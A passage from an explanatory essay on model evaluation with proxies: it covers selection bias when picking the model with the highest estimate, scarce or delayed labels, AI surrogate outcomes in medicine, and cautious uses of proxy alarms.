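| E | 78% | −4 | 74% |

The proxy's errors average zero, but the buyer chooses model D, which has the highest estimate, and expects 86% accuracy when the true figure is 80%. An estimate can be high because the model is good or because the proxy overestimated its accuracy, and choosing the highest estimate makes both more likely.

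The bias grows with the number of candidates. If 20 models all have a true accuracy of 80% and the proxy's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of three points, the highest estimate will average 85.6%. With 100 models it will average 87.5%. If the 20 true accuracies instead vary around 80% with a standard deviation of two points, the model with the highest estimate will appear to be 86.7% accurate on average but will really be 82.1% accurate. That is still better than choosing at random, which would average 80%, but more than two-thirds of the apparent 6.7-point gain is error.

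Similarly, the formula behind Schultzberg's decision rule adjusts a noisy gain towards the average of past changes. A buyer can also label a new random sample for the chosen model. The labels must be new because those that influenced the choice may also overstate that model's accuracy.

### When labels are late or missing

Evaluators who use proxies because they lack labels can often still label a small sample. A hospital that processes a million scans a year may be able to pay for expert readings of 384, and a good proxy could reduce that number. Getting enough labels is much harder for rare failures and small groups, which may require thousands even with a good proxy. If the available labels are too skewed to correct, Darmon and colleagues suggest collecting labels for the missing cases or limiting the claim to the part of the population that the labels represent.

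Late labels still allow direct measurement, but if a diagnosis takes 60 days to confirm, an estimate made today describes the model's performance two months ago. A proxy can't establish that nothing went wrong in those two months, but it can prompt people to investigate sooner, and the later labels will show how often its warnings were right.

Sometimes no outcomes are available for the relevant cases. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, consider a model trained on untreated patients to predict heart failure from electrocardiograms. Researchers could estimate a treatment's benefit by comparing the model's predictions before and after treatment, without waiting for heart failure to occur. This works only if the relation between electrocardiogram and outcome is the same in the training patients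 and the treated patients, and the treatment doesn't alter it. Neither assumption can be tested without outcomes from treated patients. For example, a drug that damaged the heart in a way the electrocardiogram didn't show would look harmless. When the assumptions are doubtful, Dean and colleagues collect a small number of real outcomes and apply prediction-powered inference.

An evaluator with no labels can still report a range of results under stated assumptions. *LLMs Judging LLMs* gives a Bayesian method for doing this, but the range is only as reliable as the assumptions about the judge.

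Using a proxy without labels is easiest to defend where a mistake leads to more caution. An OOD alarm can send a scan to a radiologist, return control of a car to its driver or move an input to the front of the labelling queue, and a false alarm then mainly wastes time. A proxy can also narrow a long list of models before anyone pays for labels. Using a proxy to justify removing human checks is much harder to defend, because a missed failure then reaches the patient. If a hospital has no labels yet, it can run the model alongside its radiologists without letting it affect treatment, and use their readings to build the first labelled sample.
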